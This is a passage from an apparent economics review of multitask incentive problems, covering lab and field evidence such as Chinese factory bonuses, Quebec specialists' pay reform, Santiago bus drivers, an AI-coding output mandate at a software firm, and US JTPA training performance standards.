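The comparison also leaves out a fixed salary and a more complicated transparent contract. A fixed salary could get balanced work from teachers who willingly put in some effort, as it did from the home contractor. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that some curved pay formula would give the agent the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost, but they prefer the coin toss because two straight-line formulas are much easier to describe and understand.

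In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) found the best contract of any form for a similar problem, in which the activities compete for the agent's effort but complement each other for the principal. The contract gives large rewards only for success on several activities at once, so the agent comes to treat them as complements too. Ederer and colleagues point out that a coin toss would not help in that model. Each activity there either succeeds or fails, and effort changes only the odds of success, so the agent cannot insure himself as Ann does, by using a little extra effort to raise his pay in the bad outcome.

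### Risk, promises and fairness

In the example, the coin itself adds very little risk. The larger cost comes from basing Ann's pay on only one test, so good luck in one subject can't offset bad luck in the other. Noise in the scores costs her the equivalent of $26, compared with $13 under a contract tailored to her that produced the same total effort. The school has to cover this cost in her salary.

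The school doesn't need a binding promise to toss a fair coin. Ederer and colleagues show that the outcome is the same if it secretly chooses the odds while the teachers are choosing their effort. They also showed, in an earlier version of the paper, that the school does at least as well if it waits to see the results and then picks a formula. It will pick the one that pays out less, which puts the higher rate on whichever task went worse. This gives the teachers another reason to balance their effort and exposes them to less risk.

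Political pressure may make it hard to keep the formula secret. In the NHS, the secrecy lasted two years before the regulator responded to demands for transparency. Managers can reasonably ask how to meet a standard they are not allowed to see. Bevan and Hood also concede that announcing an assessment in advance can make an organisation examine itself carefully.

Under the coin toss, two teachers who do identical work in different years can receive different bonuses. For Ann the difference is only $24, while luck in the test scores gives her bonus a standard deviation of $113, so a teacher who accepts test-based pay has little additional reason to object to the coin toss. The objection is much stronger for a teacher whose pupils need mostly reading, because if she teaches them mostly reading, the coin toss may leave her with almost no bonus.

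### Evidence from practice

These works provide little evidence that unpredictability reduces gaming. Ederer and colleagues offer theory and numerical calculations, not an experiment. Bevan and Hood's editorial draws on the first two years of NHS ratings but does not compare gaming before and after the regulator published its list. They disclose that Bevan worked for the regulator until September 2003.

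Ederer and colleagues cite stronger evidence that people game published formulas. Law schools, for example, cut their numbers of full-time students to raise the median test scores that count in the *U.S. News* rankings. Ederer and colleagues also cite a 2003 study in which David Dranove and colleagues found that public report cards on American hospitals and doctors encouraged providers to avoid sick patients, and even reduced patients' welfare. That study comes closest to a field test of transparency, but report cards publish providers' scores as well as revealing the weights. Providers have a reason to protect a public score, so the harm might have been just as great with a secret formula.

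An experiment by Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger (2015) may count against opaque schemes. Participants with complex incentives missed the effort level that would have paid them most by more than participants with simple incentives did. Ederer and colleagues cite this result to defend the coin toss against complicated curved contracts. But a coin toss between two formulas is harder to understand than a single piece rate, and it leads workers to balance their effort only if they see that spreading it protects them.

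## Controlled experiments in laboratories and workplaces

Laboratory researchers can easily observe work that a bonus doesn't reward, because participants choose a number to represent their effort on each task. This is harder in a workplace, so a team studying Chinese factories hired inspectors to check every unit without the workers' knowledge.

### Piece rates against promises

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, ran what they believed was the first laboratory experiment on the multitask problem. University students in Munich played employers and employees. An employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit in tokens was ten times the product of the two numbers. Eleven units of effort gave the employer 300 tokens if split 5 and 6, but only 100 if split 10 and 1.

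The employee's cost depended only on his total effort. The compulsory minimum of one unit on each task cost him 10 tokens. Each further unit cost 5 tokens up to a total of ten units and 10 tokens beyond that, so the maximum effort on both tasks cost 150 tokens. A hundred tokens were worth one euro.

The employer and employee could both see the effort spent on each task, but a binding contract could cover only the first task. The employer offered either a piece-rate contract or a bonus contract. The piece-rate contract paid a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of effort on the first task. Under the bonus contract, the employer paid a fixed wage and announced a bonus that they were free not to pay. The 33 employers and 33 employees played ten rounds, each with a new, anonymous partner, so nobody could build a reputation.

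If everyone had cared only about money, employers should have preferred the piece rate. The best piece rate leads the employee to put 9 units of effort into the first task and 1 into the second, which leaves the employer 40 tokens. Under a bonus contract, a selfish employer would never pay the bonus. The employee would foresee this and do the minimum on both tasks, leaving the employer with nothing. Either way, the pair would miss out on most of the 850 tokens they could have earned together.

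The employers offered a bonus contract 267 times out of 330, and it served them much better.

| | Piece-rate contract | Bonus contract |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted offers | 56 | 261 |
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Average effort on the first task | 8.95 | about 6 |
| Average effort on the second task | 2.75 | about 6 |
| Employer's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Total effort was nearly the same under both contracts, and the difference was not statistically significant. But employees divided their effort differently between the two tasks. This is unusually clear evidence of effort substitution because the researchers observed all the effort on both tasks.

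Employees neglected the second task less than theory predicts. Only 26 of the 56 with a piece rate put the minimum effort into it. Some of the others were probably responding to generosity, because employers who chose piece rates paid an average fixed wage of about 100 tokens, compared with the 5 a selfish employer would offer. Many employees took the high wage but ignored the second task, so the generous employers often lost money. By the last two rounds, average effort on the second task had fallen to the minimum.

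### Why employers kept their word

Under the bonus contract, an employee who gave the maximum effort on both tasks received an average bonus of more than 250 tokens, while one whose total effort was below 10 received almost no bonus. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that employers also cut the bonus by about 25 tokens for each unit of difference between the two efforts. An employee who moved one unit of effort from one task to the other, starting from an even split, would therefore have lost about 50 tokens.

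Employers paid none of the promised bonus in 45 of the 175 cases where an employee's effort across the two tasks totaled 10 or more. A quarter of employees under bonus contracts gave the minimum effort on both tasks, and about a third gave at least 9 on each.

Fehr and Schmidt explain this mixture with a theory they had published in 1999, in which some people dislike unequal payoffs and others don't care. A person's satisfaction is

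own payoff − (envy × how far behind he is) − (guilt × how far ahead he is)

where envy and guilt are weights that differ between people and are zero for a selfish person. Paying one token of bonus costs the employer one token and narrows her lead by two. An employer whose guilt weight is above ½ will therefore keep paying until the two payoffs are equal.

Suppose the fixed wage is 150 tokens and the employee gives 10 units to each task. Before any bonus, the employer has 850 tokens and the employee has nothing left after the cost of his effort. A fair-minded employer would pay him a bonus of 425. If he had done the minimum, he would have kept 140 tokens of his wage. A selfish employee should therefore work hard if he thinks that more than a third of employers are fair. An employee with envy and guilt weights of ½ should work hard only if he thinks at least half are fair, because ending up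 850 tokens behind a selfish employer hurts him more than the lost effort does. The people who care most about fairness may therefore be among those who hold back effort.

The experiment supports the multitask theory's account of how people behave, but the remedy that worked in it was a bonus contract, not the home contractor's fixed price. The bonus gives strong incentives for the whole job instead of muting them, and it relies on a judge who can see both tasks. A headteacher who cannot tell which teachers are developing pupils' thinking skills has no basis for awarding such a bonus.

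We also learn little about baseline effort from the experiment, because effort was a costly number that participants chose, with no actual work they could enjoy. In a companion experiment with a single task, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt let employers offer a generous fixed wage and ask for high effort in return, and the results were very poor. Employers in the two-task experiment could have done much the same by setting a piece rate of zero, but none did.

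Social pressure may also protect the second task. Brüggen and Moers (2007), in *The role of financial incentives and social incentives in multi-task settings*, used a two-by-two design in which agents chose how hard to work and how to divide their effort between tasks. Financial incentives raised total effort but distorted its division. Social incentives that favoured the principal's interest reduced the distortion, which made the financial incentives more effective. If the effect carries over from the laboratory, a firm whose staff care what colleagues think of their work could use stronger bonuses than one whose staff don't.

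Researchers have also used laboratory experiments to study activities that harm the principal. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Sonnemans (2011), in *Rent-seeking versus Productive Activities in a Multi-task Experiment*, studied productive work alongside rent-seeking, which is effort to win a larger share of existing wealth instead of adding to it.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five electronics and clock manufacturers in Fujian, southeast China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks, wedging components into clock modules and fitting circuits into alarm devices. They did not know they were in an experiment.

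The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected no more than 5% of the output and did not record who had made each item. A worker could therefore make careless mistakes with little fear of being identified. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit, out of the workers' sight or after the workers had gone home, and to count each worker's mistakes each hour.

Each of the nine sessions began with a baseline round of ordinary work. The researchers then chose half of the workers at random to receive a bonus for six to eight hours. The other half received a thank-you letter that offered no money. The groups swapped in the next round, so every worker experienced both conditions. In one session, workers who had been wedging an average of 597 clock components an hour were offered 0.2 yuan for every component above 700. A worker who wedged 750 in an hour earned an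 extra 10 yuan. A later group of workers at the factory earned about 60 to 65 yuan a day.

The experiment produced 2,272 hourly observations. The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the letter, and mistakes became more common. The effects differed sharply between the three factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage and the two that normally paid a piece rate.

| Normal pay | Workers | Extra output from the bonus | Defect rate with the letter | Defect rate with the bonus | Share of bonus hours in which workers reached the target |
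|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | 64 | 34% | 2.37% | 3.16% | 87% |
| Piece rate | 62 | 4% | 0.123% | 0.125% | 31% |

The defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that a worker made. Under the bonus, workers on a flat wage produced a third more per hour, and their defect rate also rose by a third. Since they were making more units, their total number of mistakes rose by nearly 80%. Output and defect rates barely changed for workers on piece rates. In the published article, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report that the loss of quality was statistically significant only for workers on a flat wage.

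Hong and colleagues put the extra output at 29.0% and 3.7%. These figures differ from those in the table because they read differences in logarithms directly as percentages, while the table converts them exactly. An earlier version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), gave 50.1% and 4.9%, but those figures compare the bonus with the baseline round and so include the letter's effect. Among workers on a flat wage, the letter alone raised output by more than 20%, with no detectable increase in the defect rate after the researchers allowed for differences between workers.

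Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate of flat-wage workers by 97%, but the simple averages rose by only about a third, which is the safer estimate. They analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hours had no mistakes. Because zero has no logarithm, they added one ten-millionth to every observation, so an hour that went from no mistakes to a few counted as an enormous proportional increase. They found similar results with other adjustments and with the defect rate itself, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

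### Why normal pay changed the response

Hong and colleagues explain the difference by how close workers already were to their limits. Suppose the first frame an hour beyond what a worker would willingly make is a burden equivalent to $1, the second $2, the third $4 and the fourth $8, and each extra frame takes a little attention away from quality. If she earns a flat wage, a $5 bonus per frame will lead her to make three extra frames. If she already earns a $5 piece rate, she is making those three frames before the bonus, which raises her total rate to $10, enough to add only the fourth. The same bonus therefore takes more attention away from quality when she starts on a flat wage.

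This depends on Hong and colleagues' added assumption that the burden rises ever more steeply, and does not follow from the multitask theory in general. In the earlier teacher example, the burden rose at a steady rate, so each increase of 0.1 in the bonus had the same effect whatever the teacher was already earning.

Under this explanation, workers in the piece-rate factory did not lower their quality much further because they had already lowered it when they first went onto piece rates. An experiment that starts after that point would miss most of the decline in quality, so its results offer little reassurance about piece rates. A clean test would be to move workers at random from flat wages to piece rates and inspect their work before and after.

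Hong and colleagues could not do that, because each factory chose its normal pay system to suit its main products. The experiment used side jobs such as packaging, so workers probably had not sorted themselves into those jobs by their taste for piece rates. But the jobs differed between the piece-rate and flat-wage sessions. Three of the four piece-rate sessions involved the same task at the same factory, wedging components into clock modules, and the fourth involved twisting metal threads. The flat-wage sessions mostly involved packing, labelling and assembling, where more can go wrong. Even in the baseline round, the defect rate in the flat-wage sessions was about 14 times that in the piece-rate sessions, perhaps because it is hard to wedge a clock component badly.

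The bonus may also have been out of reach for many piece-rate workers. They met the hourly target in only 31% of bonus hours, compared with 87% for workers on a flat wage. A worker who doesn't expect to reach the target gains nothing by cutting corners, because the bonus starts only above it. The model Hong and colleagues use does not cover this case because it assumes that everyone passes the target.

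Finally, the evidence that quality held up among piece-rate workers is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect of the bonus on their defect rate, compared with the letter, was half as large as the estimate for flat-wage workers, but it was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as that for flat-wage workers. The simple averages, 0.123% and 0.125%, are better evidence that little changed.

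### When workers think someone may be checking

Several other field experiments found no loss of quality when workers received more for quantity. They include Shearer's experiment with tree planters and others listed by Hong and colleagues, one of which Hossain and List ran in one of the same Chinese factories. Hossain and List chose jobs where managers could see the quality of each worker's output, so Hong and colleagues suspect that workers protect an unrewarded task when they know that somebody can observe it. A worker who expects to stay with a firm has a reputation to protect. Sometimes workers also pay for their own mistakes. At the autoglass company that Lazear studied, installers who earned a piece rate had to refit defective windshields at their own expense.

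An experiment with academic referees supports this explanation. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor paid some referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* for submitting their reports before a deadline. As Hong and colleagues describe it, reports arrived much sooner, and the quality of the referees' advice to the editor, who knew who had written it, did not suffer. The referees cut back only on their anonymous reports to authors, which became slightly shorter.

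According to Hong and colleagues, Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List found in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2015) that workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. Simple multitask theory can't explain this result, because a piece rate that rewarded only speed should have left quality the same or made it worse.

One possible reason is that workers draw conclusions from the pay scheme. Paying by the piece without checking quality encourages careless work, and most workers will assume that their employer knows this. Workers offered a piece rate may therefore conclude that the employer has some way of checking, and take more care in case they are caught. A flat wage gives them no such reason to expect checks. If so, the piece rate increases both the reward for speed and the expected penalty for carelessness, and quality can rise if the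 second effect is stronger.

This would also help to explain why the Chinese factories gave the opposite result. The workers there were in their regular jobs and had seen how the factory inspected its products, so a one-day bonus from management was unlikely to change their view of the inspections. Someone who has just started a temporary job knows much less about how the work is inspected. Hong and colleagues point out that several of the experiments that found no loss of quality used temporary or irregular workers, and they doubt how much those experiments show about ordinary employment.

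If no checks come, workers will eventually find out and stop treating the pay scheme as a warning. An employer who wants lasting protection would have to do some checking that workers can notice. Hong and colleagues recommend that employers who cannot pay for every part of a job at least try to observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps publicise the results. In the factories they studied, marking each item with its maker's name might have been enough.

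Generous pay can also improve quality when no one checks the work. Hong and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, people entering data for a high flat wage worked more accurately but no faster. In the other, workers paid a high piece rate improved quality even though their income did not depend on it. Some of the Munich employees likewise returned a generous wage with effort on the second task, but too rarely for employers to recover the cost. Responses to incentives may also vary with ability. When Roland Fryer and Richard Holden paid students for academic performance, they found harmful multitask effects among low-achieving students but not among high-achieving ones.

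### Longer periods, other workers and better contracts

The bonus in the Chinese factories lasted for one working day, and its effect on output did not fade during that day. But the workers learned from their letters that the scheme was short-term, so they had no reason to fear that working fast would raise their target the next month. Under a permanent scheme, that fear might make them hold back, and output would rise less. Quality could also fall further as workers learned which shortcuts went unnoticed. In Munich, employees with a piece rate neglected the second task more as they gained experience. However, a factory that kept paying such a bonus would start to get customer complaints and might begin to trace mistakes.

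The experiments also hold the workforce constant. Hong and colleagues gave the bonus to everyone who did the job, and Fehr and Schmidt assigned each student a role. In a real labour market, a firm that pays for speed will tend to attract people who like working fast and lose people who take pride in careful work. This sorting would probably make the quality problem worse, but a one-day trial can't detect it. A firm with low base pay and good career prospects might attract the opposite kind of person, so one factory's results could mislead another that copied its scheme.

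The experiments also do not show which contract is best. Fehr and Schmidt come closest, because their employers chose the contract themselves and most chose the more profitable one. But they had only two contracts to choose from, and the second task in the game was very valuable. In the factories, the researchers and managers set the target and the rate to make the bonus attractive, not to maximise profit, and Hong and colleagues did not study whether the bonus was profitable.

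Suppose that each unit offers one opportunity for a mistake. For every 100 units that flat-wage workers produced with the letter alone, about 2 were defective. With the bonus, they produced 134 units, of which about 4 were defective. By this rough calculation, the factory gained about 32 good units and 2 more bad ones, so the bonus was worthwhile unless a bad unit cost the factory as much as about 17 good ones earned. The threshold would be much lower for alarm devices, which have about five steps that a worker could get wrong, and the bonus would be a bad idea if a faulty alarm meant that nobody heard a burglary.

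The bonus averaged about 40% of base pay. If that average held for flat-wage workers, their pay rose slightly more than their output, so each unit cost a little more in wages. The bonus would then make sense only for a firm that needed extra output quickly or wanted to spread its other costs over more units, and these factories already used bonuses in their busy seasons. In an experiment at a retail bank, Kathrin Manthei and Dirk Sliwka found that using objective performance measures raised profits even though the staff had several tasks.

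## Natural experiments: what happened when pay schemes changed

Researchers usually study how people respond to a lasting change in pay through natural experiments, in which an employer or a government changes how it pays people for its own reasons, and the change affects some workers but not other, similar ones. Because nobody assigns the workers to a pay scheme at random, the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their work.

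### Specialist doctors in Quebec

Until 1999, the Canadian province of Quebec paid most specialist doctors a fee for each service to patients. The fees did not cover teaching or administration. In September 1999 the province offered a mixed scheme for hospital work, which Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008) studied in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*. Doctors who joined received CAN$300 for each half-day of 3.5 hours, plus reduced fees that averaged 41% of the old ones. The half-day payment covered treating patients, teaching and administration. It did not cover research, which hospitals or government grants usually paid for. Doctors still earned the full fees for work in private clinics.

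Suppose a specialist's services earn her $100 an hour in full fees. Under the mixed scheme, the half-day payment gives her about $86 an hour whether she treats hospital patients or teaches, and treating patients earns her another $41 in fees. Teaching instead of treating patients now costs her $41 an hour in lost pay, down from $100. She also has less reason to rush, because each extra service she fits into the hour earns her less than half of what it did. Her private clinic still pays $100 an hour, which is now less than the $127 she earns treating hospital patients. An hour of research now costs her $127 in lost pay, up from $100.

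Multitask theory therefore predicts more teaching, slower treatment, less time in private clinics and less research. Dumont and colleagues tested this with data on 2,120 specialists from 1996 to 2000, of whom 423 joined the mixed scheme and 1,697 stayed on fees. The volume of services came from billing records, and the data on hours came from an annual survey by the doctors' professional body. The body had no role in setting their pay, so the doctors had little reason to misreport their hours.

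| Activity | Pay under the old scheme | Pay under the mixed scheme | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billable services | Full fee | Reduced fee in hospital | −6.15% |
| Teaching | None | Half-day payment | +10.7% |
| Administration | None | Half-day payment | No clear change |
| Research | None | None | −14.7% |
| Time in private clinics | Full fees | Full fees | −9.1% |

The fall in research is the most useful result for the theory. The province had not changed how it paid for research, yet doctors who switched did about three-quarters of an hour less of it a week and about half an hour more teaching. Neither activity had earned them fees before the reform. Once teaching was paid, research was the only one of their main activities that the scheme did not reward. The province had wanted doctors to spend more time on teaching and administration, and part of the extra teaching probably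 replaced research.

Doctors who switched to weaker incentives earned about CAN$17,300 (8%) more a year and worked about an hour less each week.

The main threat to these findings is that doctors chose the scheme. A hospital department could join only if its members voted for it unanimously, and the doctors who joined had billed CAN$112,540 a year beforehand, compared with CAN$132,430 for those who stayed on fees. This difference is to be expected, since a doctor whose services earned more than about $145 an hour in full fees would have lost money by switching. Dumont and colleagues therefore compared each doctor's billing with that doctor's own earlier record, which removes any lasting difference between the groups. Billing had moved in parallel in the two groups before the reform, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1998.

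They could not do this for teaching and research, because many doctors reported no hours at all in those activities. They instead used a method that adjusts only for the group as a whole and for characteristics such as specialty and sex, which leaves more room for selection. Paediatricians also account for much of the response. When Dumont and colleagues left out paediatricians and general surgeons, billable services fell by only 3.3%, and they could no longer find a clear drop in research. The rise in teaching and administration is also relative, because combined hours on the two fell in both groups in 2000, but by less among the doctors who switched.

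### Did the doctors give better care?

The province also hoped that doctors would spend longer with each patient. Billable services fell by 6.15% and hours with patients by 2.57%, so the average time per service rose. The manuscript gives an increase of 3.58%, the difference between the two percentages. The published article by Dumont and colleagues gives 3.81%, the result of dividing the remaining hours (97.43%) by the remaining services (93.85%).

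This is weak evidence of better care, because time per service includes time between patients and nobody measured patients' health. The result also depends on the comparison group. When Dumont and colleagues compared the switchers with general practitioners instead of other specialists, services and hours both fell by 3.9%, so time per service did not increase. General practitioners are a worse comparison, because their hours had been moving differently before the reform, but the evidence for a gain in quality is clearly weaker than the evidence for a fall in quantity.

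### Professors who stay and professors who leave

The Quebec study followed doctors who remained in practice, but a change in rewards can also change who does the job.

De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, studied a natural experiment that strengthened professors' incentives to do research. As the theory predicts, professors moved effort from teaching to research. But tighter research requirements also led professors with lower research ability to leave. She estimated that better researchers tend to be better teachers, so those who left were also weaker teachers. Their departure raised average teaching quality while the change in effort lowered it, so the overall effect on the university's teaching is ambiguous.

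In an invented example, a department has ten professors. Students rate eight of them 6.5 out of 10 for teaching and the other two 4, so the average is 6. The university then increases its rewards for research. The eight better teachers spend less time on their courses, and their ratings fall to 6. The two weaker ones leave, and their replacements are also rated 6. The average is still 6, although everyone who stayed now teaches worse.

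A researcher who saw only the department's average rating would conclude that the unrewarded task had not suffered. For the same reason, any study that compares averages before and after a new scheme without following individuals can be misleading.

The effort of the professors who stayed is the better test of multitask theory, and it supports the theory. The average matters more to a dean, but the benefit to students in general is smaller, because professors who leave one university may well teach at another.

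Here the departures helped teaching, the unrewarded task, but that result depends on how research and teaching ability are correlated. If the best researchers had tended to be poor teachers, the departures would have added to the harm from reduced teaching effort.

### Bus drivers in Santiago

Before 2007, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a share of each fare, but two companies with new contracts for routes feeding metro stations paid a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two pay schemes on similar routes. Passengers waited 13% less for a bus when drivers were paid per passenger, but those buses had 67% more accidents per kilometre.

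Nobody paid drivers to shorten waiting times, so the first result is a case of an unrewarded outcome improving. It did so because even spacing between buses helps both passengers and drivers. If passengers arrive at a stop at random and h is the gap between one bus and the next, the average wait is

E(h)/2 + Var(h)/(2E(h))

where E(h) is the average gap and Var(h) is its variance. If a bus comes exactly every 10 minutes, the variance is zero and the average wait is 5 minutes. If the same number of buses run in pairs, the gaps alternate between 0 and 20 minutes. The average gap is still 10 minutes, but the variance is 100 and the average wait doubles to 10 minutes.

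Buses tend to bunch without anyone intending it. A late bus finds more people at each stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up. Drivers on a fixed wage lose nothing when this happens, but a driver paid per passenger loses money because the bus just ahead has already collected most of the people waiting. To help with this problem, Santiago's drivers paid freelancers known as *sapos* ("frogs") to stand at the stops, note when each bus passed and tell the next driver.

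A driver can also deal with a bus just ahead by overtaking it. In a survey described in a 2005 version of Johnson and colleagues' paper, 63% of drivers paid per passenger said they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling together. The fare was about 50 US cents, and the driver kept 10% to 20% of it, so he earned between $1 and $2 if overtaking gained him 20 more passengers. Those people would have boarded the other bus anyway, so the city gained very little, and the overtaking made the road more dangerous.

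The fare count is therefore a good measure of how well a whole bus system serves its passengers, but a distorted measure of one driver's work, because it responds to racing as well as to useful spacing. Under the earlier model of distortion, a second measure that separates the two could help. One candidate would be a bonus for keeping an even gap, which a driver couldn't earn by overtaking.

This study compares drivers working under two schemes at the same time and does not observe any driver switching between them. Only two companies paid a fixed wage, so if they also had better buses, safer roads or stricter hiring, those differences would look like effects of pay. Aggressive drivers may also have preferred to be paid per passenger. The 67% figure would then overstate how much the scheme changes the same driver's behaviour, although a company choosing a scheme would still be affected by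 which drivers it attracts. The 2005 version estimated that waits were about 10% longer on the fixed-wage routes, a slightly smaller gap than in the published version, and gave the same figure for accidents.

### Quality targets at a British employment agency

The British government piloted a team bonus at Jobcentre Plus, the agency that placed unemployed people in jobs and administered welfare benefits. The bonus depended on how a whole team performed against targets for both quantity and quality. *Incentives in the Public Sector* (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2017) compared staff who could earn the bonus with staff who couldn't, using the agency's performance and personnel records and data about local labour markets.

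Burgess and colleagues found that the bonus had no significant effect on average. It had a substantial positive effect in small teams, which fits an explanation based on free riding and peer monitoring. Suppose everyone earns £500 if the team meets its target. In a team of 10, one person's extra effort might raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth £50 to her. In a team of 100, it might raise the chance by one point, which is worth £5. Workers can also notice a colleague slacking more easily in a small team. In a 2012 version of the paper, the researchers had reported a negative response in large teams. They also estimated that the bonus was much more cost-effective than a general pay rise.

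The bonus affected quantity more than quality, which the agency measured less well. Quality did not collapse, but this is not evidence against the multitask theory, because the scheme rewarded quality too. The pilot is more like the example of the two school tests, one accurate and one noisy, than the example of the home contractor.

A target also weakens the incentive on a noisy measure. With a straight-line rate, an extra unit of effort earns the same on average however noisy the measure is. With a target, the reward for extra effort depends on how much it raises the chance of reaching the target. If the quality score depends mostly on luck, a more careful adviser is hardly more likely to meet the target, so she may as well concentrate on placing people in jobs.

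A noisy measure also makes it harder for researchers to tell how staff responded. In a preliminary analysis, Burgess and colleagues found that quantity rose where staff could earn the bonus, while two measures of quality did not improve. They suggested that this might reflect multitasking or simply a small sample. Staff may have ignored quality because it was hard to influence the score, or they may have improved or slightly neglected it without the score showing the change. US job training agencies kept detailed records on individual trainees, which provide better evidence of what staff did to meet a target.

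If members of large teams had almost no incentive to work harder on quantity, they also had no reason to take effort away from quality, so only the small teams provide much of a test of the multitask theory.

### Doubling output at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that set them a target without a piece rate. The company told them to double their output using AI tools that write code, and it measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before they become part of the product. The developers reached 2.09 times their earlier number of pull requests. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that colleagues accept) and the revert rate (the share that someone later undoes) both stayed flat.

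Developers can easily raise a count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request in the study grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. By April 2026, lines changed per developer had risen to about 2.2 times the baseline, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests at the same level of AI use. The timing also seemed inconsistent with gaming the count. Output rose by only about 9% when the mandate took effect. The larger gains began when each developer started using AI, and output took about nine months from then to double.

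These checks make splitting unlikely, but they are less useful against padding. A tool that writes code makes long pull requests easy to produce, so growth in lines changed is poor evidence that the code is worth more. The timing doesn't separate the target's effect from the tool's either, because the target may be one reason developers took up the tool and kept using it. The case therefore combines a stronger reward for measured work with a large fall in the effort it takes. In the multitask model, both changes increase the amount of measured work.

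Colleagues review each code change to protect quality, but reviewing is itself an unrewarded task, because they have the same target and an hour spent on someone else's code adds nothing to their own count. They also had much more to review, since lines changed per developer more than doubled while each developer's active days rose only from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. Unless AI tools did much of the reading, reviewers must have spent less time on each line or given up something else.

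The merge rate would not reveal hasty reviewing, because it stays flat whether reviewers examine equally good code with the same care or approve worse code more quickly. A reviewer who is short of time may find it easier to accept a change than to explain what is wrong with it.

The revert rate also misses faults that developers repair with a further change instead of undoing the original, which is often easier once other code depends on the faulty part. It misses security holes that nobody has found yet, and code that works but is hard to alter later. Recent changes have had less time to fail, so the latest figures look better than they will eventually be. Even if the rate stays flat, total failures rise with the number of pull requests. If developers revert 2% of pull requests, they undo 2 out of 100 before the mandate and about 4 out of 209 after it.

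*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports one check for hidden repairs. After their AI-written pull requests, developers did not open fixes more often than new features. But a different developer may do the repair. The study also lacked the company's issue-tracker records, which would link each fix to a fault, so it could not show whether the additional fixes dealt with old defects or defects in the new code. It sorted pull requests into fixes and features by their titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, so part of any change in the proportion of fixes may come from how the titles are worded.

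To check whether quality had fallen, a firm could trace each serious fault to the change that caused it and record how long reviewers spent on each pull request. It would also need to look at the effect on developers, because the share of their activity outside normal working hours rose from 7% to 11%, a burden that merge and revert rates don't measure.

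## Records from US federal job training programs

The US government's main training programme for poor adults in the 1980s and 1990s rewarded local agencies for their trainees' jobs and wages, while a randomised experiment estimated how much the training itself added to people's earnings. Researchers could therefore compare the rewarded measure with the benefit it stood for, which is rarely possible in studies of incentive pay. At the software company, for example, nobody could say what the extra code was worth.

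The programme that Congress set up under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 was the primary federal training programme for disadvantaged people until 1998, according to Barnow and Smith. More than 600 local agencies ran it, offering classroom teaching, subsidised training at private firms and help with finding work, mostly through contractors. In 1993 the programme's budget of about $4.1 billion covered only 1% to 3% of the people who qualified (Courty, Kim and Marschke, 2008, *Curbing cream-skimming*), so agencies had to choose among them.

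The law aimed to raise trainees' earnings and employment and to reduce their dependence on welfare. Success therefore meant that trainees earned more than they would have without the training. But the awards depended on how many trainees had jobs, and how much they earned, soon after they left the program. An agency could do well on those measures by training people who were about to find good jobs anyway.

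### How the awards worked

The US Department of Labor chose the measures. From 1993 to 1998 it used two for adults: the share of former trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving and the average weekly earnings of those who did. It calculated each for all adults and separately for welfare recipients. In earlier years the main measure was the share who had a job on the day they left.

Each agency had a numerical standard to reach on each measure. States decided how many standards an agency had to meet and how much it earned for doing so. Courty and colleagues put the average award at about 7% of a successful agency's budget, and the highest awards in some states at about 60%. Between 1993 and 1998, about 23% of agencies failed the employment standard and 6% failed the earnings standard.

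An agency added the award to its budget for the next year, with fewer restrictions than on its regular funds, but could not pay it to staff as a bonus. According to Cragg's *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting* (1995), a state also had to replace an agency's officials if the agency missed the minimum standards two years in a row.

An agency that cared only about its trainees could still have a reason to distort its work. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) show this in *The Performance of Performance Standards* with a model in which the award pays for next year's training. Suppose that each dollar an agency spends raises its trainees' lifetime earnings by $2. Choosing easier clients this year gives up $100,000 of those gains but raises the agency's chance of a $200,000 award by 50 percentage points. The award would produce $400,000 of gains next year, so the extra chance is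 worth $200,000, and the agency should choose the easier clients. If many agencies do this and few win, the programme as a whole can produce smaller gains.

The government had practical reasons for rewarding results instead of gains. To estimate a gain, researchers have to work out what trainees would have earned without the program, which takes years and costs a lot. Managers need feedback sooner, and agencies would probably have disputed the estimates.

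Agencies chose whom to enrol, which services to give them and when to record them as finished. All three choices affect the performance measures, but only the choice of services divides effort between tasks, as in the multitask model. The choice of clients determines who gets a training place, and the choice of recording date need not change anyone's training.

### Did good results mean large gains?

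The experiment, the National JTPA Study, took place at 16 of the agencies. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could use the programme or a group that could not use it for 18 months. They surveyed both groups after about 18 months, and part of the sample again after about 30 months.

An experiment can measure a group's average gain from training but not each person's gain. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group, they estimated the average gain and calculated the results that would have counted towards awards. They then tested whether groups with better results had larger gains.

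| Difference in the group's measured result | Women's gain over 18 months | Women's gain over 30 months | Men's gain over 18 months | Men's gain over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more in hourly wage on leaving | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
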